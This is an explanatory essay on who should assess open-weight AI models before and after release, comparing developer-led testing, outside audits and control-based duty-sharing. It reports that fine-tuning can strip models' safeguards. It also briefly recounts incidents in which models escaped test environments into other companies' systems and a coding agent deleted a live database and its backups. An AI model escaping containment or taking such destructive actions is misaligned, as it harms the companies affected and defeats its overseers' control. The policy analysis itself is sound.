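# Who should assess the risks of open-weight AI models, when, and by what criteria

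## What happens when a model's weights are published

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has posted the trained model online for anyone to download, run and change. Most people know AI through closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which stay on the company's servers and receive users' text there. Open-weight language models became popular after Meta released Llama in 2023. During 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by about four months on average, according to the research group Epoch AI. Open-weight models offer privacy, lower cost and material for independent research. But once a model is published, its developer can no longer control how people use it, including any help it can give with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Governments, developers and researchers therefore disagree about who should assess the dangers of such a model, when they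 should do so, and what findings should stop or delay its release.

NTIA, the US government agency that studied open-weight models under a 2023 executive order, describes weights as the numerical parameters that determine what output a model gives for an input such as a question. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers until the model predicts text well, and the final values hold most of what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights, the software to run them and enough hardware can use the model.

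A closed model's weights stay with the developer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights but need not say what data it used or how the training went. Open source is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires the training code and information about the training data as well as the weights. OLMo, from the US research institute Ai2, comes with its data and code, as AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* points out, but few well-known models do. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in September 2026, and none met the Open Source Initiative's data requirement, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The missing information makes models harder to assess, because an outsider with the weights can test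 what a model does but cannot look up what went into it.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a current example. Moonshot first offered it as a service on its own servers on 23 October 2026, then put the weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, on 4 November. Anyone may use, modify and redistribute the model, subject to two commercial conditions described in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A firm that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display the model's name. When Moonshot published the predecessor, Kimi K3, in July, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gave the company credit for consistently writing "open weight" rather than "open source".

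### The steps from training data to use

Nine steps separate the first choice of data from a user's question to the model. The developer alone controls the early steps, and other people take over after the weights are published.

| Step | Who acts | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Developer | What the model gets the chance to learn |
| Pre-training (the long first run, on general data) | Developer | The model's size and its broad knowledge |
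| Post-training (later training in skills and conduct) | Developer | How the model follows instructions, what it refuses |
| Testing | Developer, sometimes outside testers | Whether the model goes back for more training, waits, or stays closed |
| Publication | Developer | The date, the licence, the version |
| Hosting | Sites that store the weights; companies that run the model for others | Whether to offer the model at all; filters, monitoring and bans on their own service |
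| Adaptation | Anyone with the weights and enough computing power | The weights themselves, and so both skills and refusals |
| Deployment | An organisation that builds the model into a product or its own work | The choice of version, the filters around it, who gets access |
| Use | The person making the request | What to ask, and what to do with the answer |

Moonshot removed hacking-related material from K3.1 Pro's training data and tried to keep the model's general coding skill, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. One reason to act that early is that models pick up most of their core knowledge in pre-training and developers then find it hard to remove, as noted in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey of safeguards research by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026).

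Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by putting Kimi K3 through another large round of reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever scored well) across hundreds of fields, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The new model therefore probably inherited whatever hacking knowledge K3 already had, and filtering the later material could not undo that. Moonshot measured the effect of its precautions with its own test, in which models find and exploit software flaws in a controlled setting. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, below the 90.5% of a similar version without the precautions but still above K3's score.

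Once a model's weights are published, other parties quickly begin hosting, adapting and deploying it. Seven companies were already offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, when its weights appeared in July. Adapters can fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of examples), compress it, or merge it with another. NTIA stresses that this is much cheaper and takes much less skill than training a model from scratch. A team in Taiwan can use these techniques to add its own language, but they are also available to people with worse intentions. Deployers take on jobs that the vendor of a closed model would do for them. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* lists infrastructure, cybersecurity, software updates and legal compliance among these jobs.

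One person can also fill several of these roles. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them on rented machines is host, adapter, deployer and user at once, so no one else screens their requests before they reach the model.

### What the developer gives up

A developer can reverse almost any decision about a closed model, and can publish its weights at any time, but it cannot recall the weights once they are published. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI cannot withdraw those copies. Hugging Face could delete the files, but anyone who already has them could still share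 them. NTIA notes that the French company Mistral first released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed to have no central point of control. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, call release "one-directional".

Much of the protection around a closed model comes from filters, separate programs that scan what users type and what the model writes and block whatever looks dangerous. These filters run on the developer's servers, where users cannot disable them. A developer can publish filters alongside open weights, and a careful deployer will use them, but anyone running a private copy can leave them off. The same is true of the hidden marks that some services add to label text or images as AI-generated.

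Refusals are harder to remove because training builds them into the weights, but people who have the weights can change them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI, tested 21 open-weight models and found that all of them could be altered to bypass their protections. Those models had at most 8 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi's size, so the result alone does not show that the same is true of the largest models. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make removing them laborious. They also report that people who modify models have already published thousands of text models with the safeguards deliberately disabled.

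Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, harmless training data had this effect, so a company that adapts a model for customer service may make it less safe without knowing it. Closed models have weaknesses too. Users find wordings that get past the refusals, and some developers sell fine-tuning of their closed models, which NTIA says can have a similar effect. But the developer of a closed model can still see much of this and respond.

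A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the ability to see how people use the copies they run themselves. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it had found to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on a system the company controls. If those people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would have had no accounts to ban and no record to study. Hospitals and banks value this same privacy because it lets them use a model without sending anyone's records to an outside company.

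Faults are also harder to repair once a model's weights are published. The developer of a closed model can fix a fault for every user by updating the model on its servers, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people install it. Tse and colleagues worry most about popular base models, where one unrepaired flaw can make many products fail in the same way. It may also be unclear who should be held responsible for the damage, because several parties in several countries may have modified the model. The original developer may have disclaimed responsibility at release, as Moonshot AI did when it supplied Kimi K3 "as is" under a licence that excludes liability for any harm from its use.

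In practice, the effects of publishing weights are somewhat less drastic for the very largest models. The weights of K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, and no ordinary home computer can run them. For Kimi K3, Mozilla listed a set-up with 64 or more specialised chips. Most people will therefore use such a model through a commercial host, which can filter, monitor and ban much as the developer of a closed model does. NTIA expects legal takedown requests to have more effect on large models for this reason, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the most capable models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. However, such groups can rent the machines they need, and a group that does not need the strongest model can use a smaller one.

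### Who publishes the strongest models, and why

Nearly all of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from China. *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, names only two notable exceptions, both American: Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines, and Nemotron, from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Leading Chinese developers include Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. OpenAI and Google also publish open-weight models but keep their most capable ones closed.

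Developers can benefit commercially from publishing the weights of expensive models. In July 2026, three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, and US export controls make it hard for Chinese developers to buy more advanced chips. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, argues in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other companies spread the model using their own machines, while Moonshot continues to sell access itself. Other developers use open models to attract customers for their other products, such as NVIDIA's chips, IBM's consulting and software, and Alibaba's cloud services. The Chinese state also funds the practice, including through an $8 billion national fund for the AI industry.

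These motives affect how much time there is to check a model. RedMonk found that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after a model's launch, while American ones often take a hundred days or more, if they publish at all. Early on, these delays were mostly for safety reviews, but RedMonk thinks the reasons are now more often commercial. K3.1 Pro's weights came out 12 days after its launch. NTIA, in discussing gradual release, cites an estimate that substantial research into a model's effects on society takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

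### Who, when and by what criteria

Several parties could assess the risk. The developer knows the training data and is the only one that can withhold the weights, but it often has a commercial reason to publish them and soon loses track of how people use the model. Hosts, adapters and deployers are closer to actual use, but each sees only part of it, and none can undo the release.

If a model is assessed before publication and the result is bad, the weights can still be withheld. But much of the evidence about real harm comes later, and NTIA concedes that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the models have been released.

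In discussing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would push hacking ability beyond the existing frontier. That limit rises whenever someone else builds a more dangerous model. A developer could instead set a fixed level of danger and withhold the weights of any model above it, however capable existing models are.

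## The view that developers must assess before release and outsiders must check

One view is that the developer should be mainly responsible for assessing a model's risks, and should finish the assessment before anyone else can download the model. Anthropic, which develops Claude, holds a version of this view. The argument has four premises.

1. Publication is the last moment of full control. Until then the developer can retrain the model, delay it or keep it closed.
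2. Before publication, only the developer has everything a full test needs: the weights, the training data, the records of how training went and the people who built the model.
3. Nobody who comes later can undo a mistake, because hosts and deployers cannot recall the copies either.
4. The developer usually gains from publishing, so it should not be the only judge of whether publishing is safe.

The claims about control and irreversibility are the firmest. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes two partial remedies: stopping further downloads, which slows the spread, and publishing a safer replacement so that people lose interest in the old version.

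The claim about testing is weaker. Government specialists know more about biological weapons than most AI companies do. Once the weights are public, many outsiders can also study them and may find what the developer missed, but by then the developer has decided to publish. So the premise supports making the developer responsible for getting the tests done, which may mean letting outsiders do them, but it does not show that the developer should do them alone.

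### Why outsiders would need the weights

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, argues that outside auditors need full access. An auditor who can only type questions and read answers tests the model with its refusals in place, but someone who downloads the weights can train those refusals away. To estimate the worst that could happen, the auditor has to fine-tune the model as an attacker would and then measure what it can do. The institute's safeguards researchers consider such audits one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, along with careful selection of training data. They describe their ratings as best guesses that later research could change.

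The institute's approach also helps answer a common objection, that testing an open-weight model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards afterwards. If the auditor removes the safeguards before measuring, the result still applies to a copy whose owner has done the same. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an article for Tech Policy Press, replies that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too, for example by fine-tuning them. This answer is less complete, because the developer of a closed model decides who may fine-tune it and can withdraw their access.

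MacCarthy argues mainly that a company that builds a model should have to reduce the model's foreseeable risks to an acceptable level, and that publishing the weights is a separate business decision that does not remove this duty. MacCarthy's example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a configuration error during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in letting it skip the tests that 1.1 went through just because Meta intends to give it away. The article criticises the US government's voluntary review programme, which reportedly left out open-weight models in August 2026.

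MacCarthy accepts that the argument also requires someone to have the power to keep a model off the market if it fails. Without that power, testing gives the public information but leaves the decision with the developer.

### Anthropic's position

Anthropic set out its position during a dispute over Chinese models. After Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, some US officials reportedly considered barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, responded with an open letter defending open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of using safety to protect its closed-model business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

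Anthropic published a reply from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition but do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead asked for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and mandatory safety testing.

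The testing would cover all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. It would check for cyber, biological and alignment risks, the last meaning signs that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Amodei thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones, because developers can hardly monitor them and cannot withdraw them. But he wants tests to settle whether they are, and whether developers can reduce the risk. He also wants tests to settle the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders, which he doubts in the case of biology. He concedes that testing would have to be global to work and that the Chinese government would have to take part, which is a large condition given China's lead in open-weight models.

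A month earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had compared advanced models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. He proposed a regime like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test each model above a threshold of computing power, and the government could block or reverse the release of any model that failed. The June list of risks was slightly different: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

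The comparison fits open weights only in part. A regulator can ground an aircraft after it has entered service, and can order a company to switch off a closed model, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Accident reports are also harder to get. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposals written for the Institute for Security + Technology, Khan (2026) points out that incident-reporting rules are designed for developers who can monitor their models in use. Developers of open-weight models cannot, so such rules would in effect exempt them. Oversight of an open-weight model therefore depends almost entirely on checks before release, whereas aircraft regulators also rely on checks after the first flight.

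### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* observes that companies with closed models stand to gain if governments look harder at open ones. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which an industry's largest firms shape the rules so that smaller rivals cannot keep up. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has made the charge repeatedly. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) reports that Sacks predicts a regulator would leave models in long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China. (The DMV issues driving licences in the United States and is known for long waits.) Smaller and open-source developers also worry that customers may come to prefer closed models that carry the government's approval, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*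 (2026).

The charge seems plausible because Anthropic already tests its models for these dangers, so it would lose less than most developers from a rule requiring everyone to do so.

Amodei replies that the rules would exempt less capable models. He told his critics that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller competitors. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover a developer only if it trained models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In July, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, put forward a plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, that would also exempt models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups and universities.

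This answer works well for a university laboratory or a small company adapting someone else's model. It works less well for a developer whose open-weight models come close to the best closed ones, the kind of competitor closed companies have most reason to fear. Khan describes the tests as a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the top tier. The burden on such a start-up depends on where the threshold lies and who pays for the tests.

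The exemption also weakens safety. Under Anthropic's figures, a developer that trained a dangerous model cheaply and earned little from it would have no obligations, and neither would someone who took a published model and trained it to be better at hacking. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that a threshold based on capability may eventually work better than one based on computing power. That would be closer to Amodei's July wording, "all sufficiently capable models", but it would also cover small companies with strong models, which would revive the complaint about unfair burdens. It is hard to see a threshold that fully satisfies both concerns.

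Whether the premises are true does not depend on the commercial motive. A better question is whether Anthropic would accept rules that bind it, and its record on that is mixed. It backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a version without them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's own draft federal bill, which became public in October, "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival bill already in the House, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

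### Who should do the checking

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all want outsiders to examine the most capable models before public release. Their plans from the summer of 2026 differ on which outsiders should do this. CAISI, in the table, is the US government's centre for testing AI models.

| Plan | Who tests | Who pays | What follows from a bad result |
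|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI | Government | The developer publishes the findings and its response, but may still release |
| Anthropic | Independent evaluators, perhaps licensed; a government agency might take over later | Developers, possibly through a common fund; perhaps government | An agency could seek fines or a halt to further releases |
| Hassabis | A new standards body under federal oversight | Mostly industry | Nothing binding at first; later, no entry to the US market |

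No one who holds this view wants to abolish self-assessment. A developer's own staff can test a model during training, already know the model, and do not have to share secrets outside the company. But they are not independent. Özcan and colleagues found that Meta published no assessment of its most advanced open-weight models against its own safety framework when it released them in 2025. They also note that one company can judge a model too dangerous to release while another releases a similar one after minimal tests. "Self-assessment is not enough," Anthropic writes, though it would still have developers run the first round of tests and then ask an evaluator to review them.

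Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence of **private assessors** in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to have access to a model's internals, the training process, company records and staff, under strict confidentiality. They sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest the auditor can rule out serious deception. The best current practice reaches only the first level, and the top two are not yet feasible. Their proposal covers models up to a year behind the state of the art, so it would include the best open-weight models of 2026.

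The authors argue that with private auditors, the public would not have to rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed. Khan objects that the company under audit would hire and pay the auditor. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare an evaluator funded by AI companies with the credit-rating agencies, which charged the issuers they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between an auditing job and an AI company. Anthropic suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign good ones at random, so that developers cannot choose a lenient one.

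These measures do not create more auditors, and Khan thinks there are barely any qualified ones. Outside testers also make mistakes. Irregular, an independent testing company, reportedly made the configuration error that let Muse Spark 1.1 onto the internet, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*. Full-access audits also create a security risk, because an auditor who has removed a model's safeguards and strengthened its dangerous skills through training has a model worth stealing. Anthropic would therefore require evaluators to meet security standards that match their access.

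Hassabis's standards body is a compromise between private and public assessment. It is modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, is funded by the industry and answers to a federal regulator. Industry funding could pay for scarce experts and large amounts of computing, but it could also make the body reluctant to act against the industry. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a consultancy's finding that FINRA labelled no brokerages as risky in its first year with the power to do so, although at least 13 appeared to qualify. Nguyen and colleagues would spend industry money on shared testing tools and keep it away from the people who write the standards.

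Hassabis also proposes that developers submit models for review up to 30 days before release. Chinese developers usually publish weights within two weeks of a launch, so a full 30-day review would have to start before the launch or delay publication of the weights.

A government body would be the assessor most independent of the companies. Khan argues that with only about five frontier developers, the United States may not need a private market for assessment, and that government assessors could start sooner. They could also draw on classified knowledge of weapons. The count of five looks low if the same rules cover open-weight developers, since Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai would also need assessment. *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), a comparison of nine existing oversight regimes, also favours public bodies for safety-critical tests that need deep access, and publicly supervised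 private auditors for other work. It estimates that a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff.

Those people are hard to recruit because most of them work for the companies, at salaries that governments struggle to match. A House draft implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan expects the shortage of experts to be a bigger constraint than the cost of computing. The shortage matters more under OpenAI's plan, which lets a developer release a model without penalty if CAISI misses its deadline. The check is therefore weakest when the agency is busiest. Khan would prefer a limited extension. A missed deadline is more serious for open-weight models because the developer cannot withdraw them after a late finding, as it could a closed model.

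Assessors who are independent of the companies can still be subject to political influence. CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and Kahn reports that the administration had replaced its original choice because he once worked for Anthropic. In June the administration had effectively restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* calls this a de facto licensing scheme, and Congress had passed no law to set its terms.

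Anthropic's October draft would guard against such discretion by requiring the Commerce Department to get an order from a federal judge to halt a model. The judge could grant one only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An order could shut down a closed model months after its launch, but for an open-weight model it would have to come before the weights were released.

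## The view that each actor should answer for what it controls

A second view is that, because publishing a model's weights divides control among many people, the duties should be divided in the same way. Its supporters want publication to be the norm. Developers would still test their models, but governments would rarely block a release, and the people who later host, adapt, deploy and use the model would do much of the work of preventing harm.

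Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, made this case in his July 2026 essay *Responsibility follows control*. He points out that people, not the model, decide what data it can reach, which tools it can use and whether it may act without approval. They make these decisions at different points, and he wants each of them to answer for their own.

| Actor | What it controls | What it answers for |
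|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, capability tests, documentation, the decision to publish | Testing and release |
| Host | What it displays about a model's origin, security checks on files, access restrictions | Provenance (where a file comes from) and integrity (that nobody has tampered with it) |
| Product builder | The data and tools the system can reach, which actions need a person's approval, what the system logs | Permissions and deployment |
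| User | What to do with the product | Deliberate misuse |

Drawing on his experience with Drupal, Buytaert does not hold the project responsible for a fraudulent website merely because the site uses its code. The person who runs the site controls it. But the project does control how it handles privately reported security flaws. Its security team keeps a flaw quiet while it prepares a fix, then publishes the fix and tells site owners to upgrade. The project cannot make them upgrade, just as the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

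The table has no row for people who adapt models, because Buytaert mentions fine-tuning but gives those who do it no duty of their own. Under his principle, they would answer for whatever they changed.

An earlier map of the chain does include them. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) follows a model from the suppliers of data and computing power through to its users. The report came out of a workshop held in April 2024 by GitHub and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together. One of its examples is sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. The developer can screen such material out of the training data, the adapter can add filters, the host can act against models tailored to produce it, the app maker can let people report it, and social networks can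 limit its spread.

The report names lead actors for each of 15 such measures. Developers are among the leads for 12, hosts for five and adapters for only one. So even a scheme designed to share the work leaves developers with most of it. Srikumar and colleagues also warn that in a long chain, responsibility can end up "falling through the cracks".

One way to reduce gaps in responsibility is to consider the control an actor could develop as well as the control it has today. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) would give a task to whoever has the information or ability to act on a risk, or the opportunity to develop that ability. Under that rule, a developer could not escape a duty by choosing not to investigate. It would also be a mistake to give duties to people who cannot carry them out. According to *Regulating AI Agents*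 (2026), software suppliers have sometimes shifted risk management onto their users, which can make it less effective.

### Cars instead of drugs

More than a decade ago, Buytaert called for something like an FDA for software, based on how the US agency approves new drugs. He has since given up that idea. The FDA approves a drug for its intended uses, but people use a general-purpose AI model for many different things, so a regulator would not know which uses to approve.

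He now prefers a comparison with cars. The US government sets safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them. Drivers must pass a test. States limit drivers' blood alcohol levels and require bars to be licensed. In many states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can also be liable for harm the customer then causes. Each rule applies to whoever controls one decision, and no single rule has to prevent every crash.

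The police can often find a driver through the car's number plate, and manufacturers can recall faulty cars, but open weights lack these advantages. The comparison with cars also implies a lighter check than Anthropic wants, because American car makers certify their own vehicles, while Anthropic would add an outside evaluator.

Buytaert would let a government block a release only when safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. The government would need clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

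1. Would releasing the model make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people can already use?
2. Would blocking the release meaningfully reduce that danger, and not merely shift access to another country or channel?

He defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparably systemic, which excludes fraud and ordinary product failures. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that level, though he thought one eventually would.

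The second condition is hard to meet while developers in several countries publish similarly capable models. If the US government blocked an American model no more capable than Kimi K3, anyone who wanted that capability could download K3 instead. So the test would mostly catch models well ahead of everything already published.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) offers some evidence that restrictions drive activity out of sight. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. Neither finding directly concerns open-weight models. They show that some people evade restrictions, but restrictions can still reduce the danger when that happens.

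### The industry letter of July 2026

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the open letter that Anthropic declined to sign, makes a broader case for publishing weights. Microsoft coordinated the letter, which appeared on 24 July 2026, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Days earlier, a White House official had accused a Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's technology, and the Treasury secretary had said sanctions were possible.

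The signers concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They accept that the developer loses control of the weights after release, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they reject prohibition as the remedy, partly because they think defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They make three other claims for openness:

- **Competition.** Start-ups and universities can build on an advanced model without paying to train one. That creates rivalry among cloud providers, chip makers and application companies as well as among model developers.
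- **Customer control.** An organisation can keep its own data, adapt the model and run it where it likes, without depending on one supplier. Gomes extends this argument to whole countries. Only 39 host public cloud regions, and 30 of those have the specialised chips that AI needs, so for most countries a downloaded model is one of the few ways to run AI themselves.
- **Outside scrutiny.** Many researchers can examine a published model and find its flaws. Closed models, by contrast, can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and relying on a few of them means that one failure affects a great many people.

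An incident earlier that month supports the point that closed models can be dangerous too. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models, undergoing a hacking test with their safeguards switched off, broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it. However, the incident does not show that open-weight models are safer, and OpenAI could at least stop running the models involved. Most outside scrutiny of open weights also comes too late to stop their release.

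The letter had 25 signers at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. OpenAI joined that evening, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, endorsed the letter the next day, according to Infobae's *Las grandes tecnológicas le escribieron a Washington* (2026). Google and Amazon are both on the later list, which had more than 270 names by 3 August.

Many of these companies benefit from open weights. For example, Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. Signing also committed the companies to very little. Shivam reports in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance three days later, and that neither Google nor OpenAI joined. The alliance's members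 are meant to contribute security research, code and models.

The letter's signers ask for shared evaluation tools, for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" and for no premature restrictions, but they do not settle who should assess a model. They also do not propose requiring anyone to test a model before publishing it, and in that respect Buytaert asks more of developers than they do.

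### A company's model deletes its records

Suppose a property manager downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on old letters to tenants and connects it to the tenancy database. An employee asks the model to remove duplicate entries, and it deletes every record.

Under the control principle, most of the responsibility falls on the company. As product builder, it gave the model permission to delete, did not require anyone to approve the deletion and kept no separate backup. As adapter, it changed the model and could have tested it again afterwards. The developer would share the blame if it had skipped reasonable tests, or had found that the model tended to run destructive commands and left this out of the documentation. The host would be at fault only if the file it hosted did not match the description on its page. The employee made an ordinary request and did nothing wrong.

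A very similar incident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and its recent backups in nine seconds, according to Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The agent had access credentials with broad permissions. The cloud provider's system deleted the data without requiring confirmation, and it stored the backups on the same volume as the live data. PocketOS's founder considered these arrangements more important than the model's mistake.

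Claude is a closed model, but that made little difference. Anthropic controlled the weights but had not issued the credentials or decided where the backups went. The company did control the training, and the model had guessed at the effect of its command instead of checking, so by Buytaert's principle Anthropic would bear some of the responsibility. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) supports this division, arguing that owning a deployed system does not by itself make a company responsible for layers it cannot control.

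Testing before release would have given limited protection in either case, because the developer could not know what access deployers would grant. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes deployers, who adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs, as often smaller and less technically capable than developers. They may not be able to do the necessary checks, but here the principle at least assigns responsibility to a company that someone can find and sue, and that has its own reasons to be more careful next time.

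### An attacker nobody can identify

Suppose someone downloads the same model under a false name, trains away its refusals on rented machines, and uses it to break into a hospital's network and demand a ransom. The attacker is the adapter, deployer and user, and is clearly responsible, but nobody can find them. The site that hosted the weights supplied a genuine file. The developer tested the model and documented the results before publishing it. The hospital has nobody to hold to account, because everyone who can be found has done what the principle requires.

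This gap is well known. Gomes notes that liability gives commercial firms an incentive to take care but does not address non-commercial misuse. Tse and colleagues treat it as an open question who bears responsibility when someone modifies a published model to do harm.

Two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, spent 293 days studying open-weight models on machines that anyone could reach over the internet. They found hundreds of instances where someone had explicitly removed the safeguards, according to a Reuters story in Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026). They could read the operators' standing instructions for about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. This figure measures potential harm and excludes models on private machines, which a careful attacker would use.

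Srikumar and colleagues would treat the two examples differently. They distinguish reckless use, which product-safety rules can reduce, from deliberate misuse, which may call for protecting the public directly, for example through stricter security at biological laboratories. For the hospital, that would mean better network defences. This is sensible, but the potential victims would have to pay for it.

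The only other decision anyone controls is the developer's decision to publish, and the principle is ambiguous about it. Buytaert says developers answer for release, but his Drupal example suggests that they do not answer for what strangers do with the result. Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance takes a middle position in the Reuters story, saying that developers are not responsible for every misuse but have a duty to anticipate foreseeable harms, document the risks and provide tools to reduce them.

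Buytaert accepts that if a model made catastrophe much easier, its release could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. But he sets the bar for blocking a release far above an attack on one hospital. In that case, he would allow the release and rely on the law to deal with criminals, as societies already do with other software.

### What the first view replies

Responding to the letter in a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei concedes that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He disputes the claim that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. He also warns that a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while the defence would take years, which would leave later actors little time to respond.

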